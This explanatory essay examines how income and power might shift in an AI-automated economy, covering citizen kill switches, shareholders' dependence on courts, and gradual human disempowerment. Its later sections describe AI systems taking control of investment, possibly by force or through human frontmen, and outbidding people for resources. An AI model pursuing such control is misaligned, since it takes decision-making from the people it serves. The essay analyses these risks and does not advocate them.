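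Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the proposal might sound cartoonish and would carry immense risks if done badly. If each of America's 270 million adults had a switch that could destroy equipment, and one in a thousand used it each year out of anger, by mistake or under blackmail, there would be 270,000 incidents annually. A hacker who found a flaw in a common type of switch could disable much of the economy at once. Some of the equipment would presumably run hospitals and power stations.

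Switches would be safer if they could only pause a machine, or if nothing stopped until many owners agreed. Bostrom's proposal to give foreign governments keys to data centres works this way. But a group is easier to obstruct than an individual, because a government could arrest the organisers or block their messages. It could also confiscate the switches, or threaten people into handing them over. The switches would therefore work best if people had them before a government had an automated police force.

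### Who protects the shareholders?

Shareholders' income also depends on the state. A share is an entry in a register, and it is worth something only because courts would make the company honour it. Someone who owns an index fund and does no work contributes no more labour to a fully automated economy than someone who lives on a basic income, so if governments stopped protecting people they didn't need, many shareholders would be in danger too.

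A large fortune does not guarantee its owner's safety from the state. In 2003 the Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos and then the richest man in Russia. The government used tax claims to break up the company and transfer most of it to state ownership. In 2014 an international tribunal awarded former shareholders $50 billion, which Russia refused to pay.

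Governments that want new investment have a reason to treat shareholders better than people on benefits. Promises not to expropriate foreign investors rely on the same reason. That reason would weaken if AI companies could pay for all their growth from their own profits. Shareholders would then have some interest in keeping courts and elections strong for everyone, although some might prefer a private bargain with whoever controlled the police.

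### If AI systems controlled the income

The argument so far assumes that people would decide where the money goes. Growiec and colleagues also consider an economy in which AI systems decide. Managers might gradually hand over the power to invest and spend because companies that did so earned more, or AI systems might take that power by force. The systems could hold it through legal personhood, authority to act for their parent companies, or human frontmen, or they could hold it illegally.

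Shareholders could lose their income while still owning their shares. If AI systems ran a company and reinvested all of its profit, its owners would receive nothing unless they could replace the management or sell their shares. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could supervise such decisions, which might be too fast, too numerous and too complex to follow. Governments would have a similar problem if they relied on AI to assess and collect taxes.

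As long as AI systems respected human property, two economies could grow side by side. Suppose people own 90% of all capital and AI systems control the other 10%. If people's capital grows by 5% a year and AI capital by 20%, the AI systems have more than half after 17 years. After 51 years people have only 1%, although their capital is 12 times larger than at the start. People could be much richer than before and still have almost no say in what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Growiec and colleagues add that inequality among people might fall again, because no person would own the fast-growing part of the economy.

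The two economies would still compete for land, energy and minerals. AI systems could outbid people for these resources, making even necessities too expensive, or could take all physical capital. In that case, AI systems would set human incomes, possibly at zero, and share ownership and tax law would have no effect.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) accepts that AI systems may come to control much of the economy, but argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a good reply as long as governments can enforce their rules against the systems they depend on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Voters can still interrupt it in some places. In the November elections, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.
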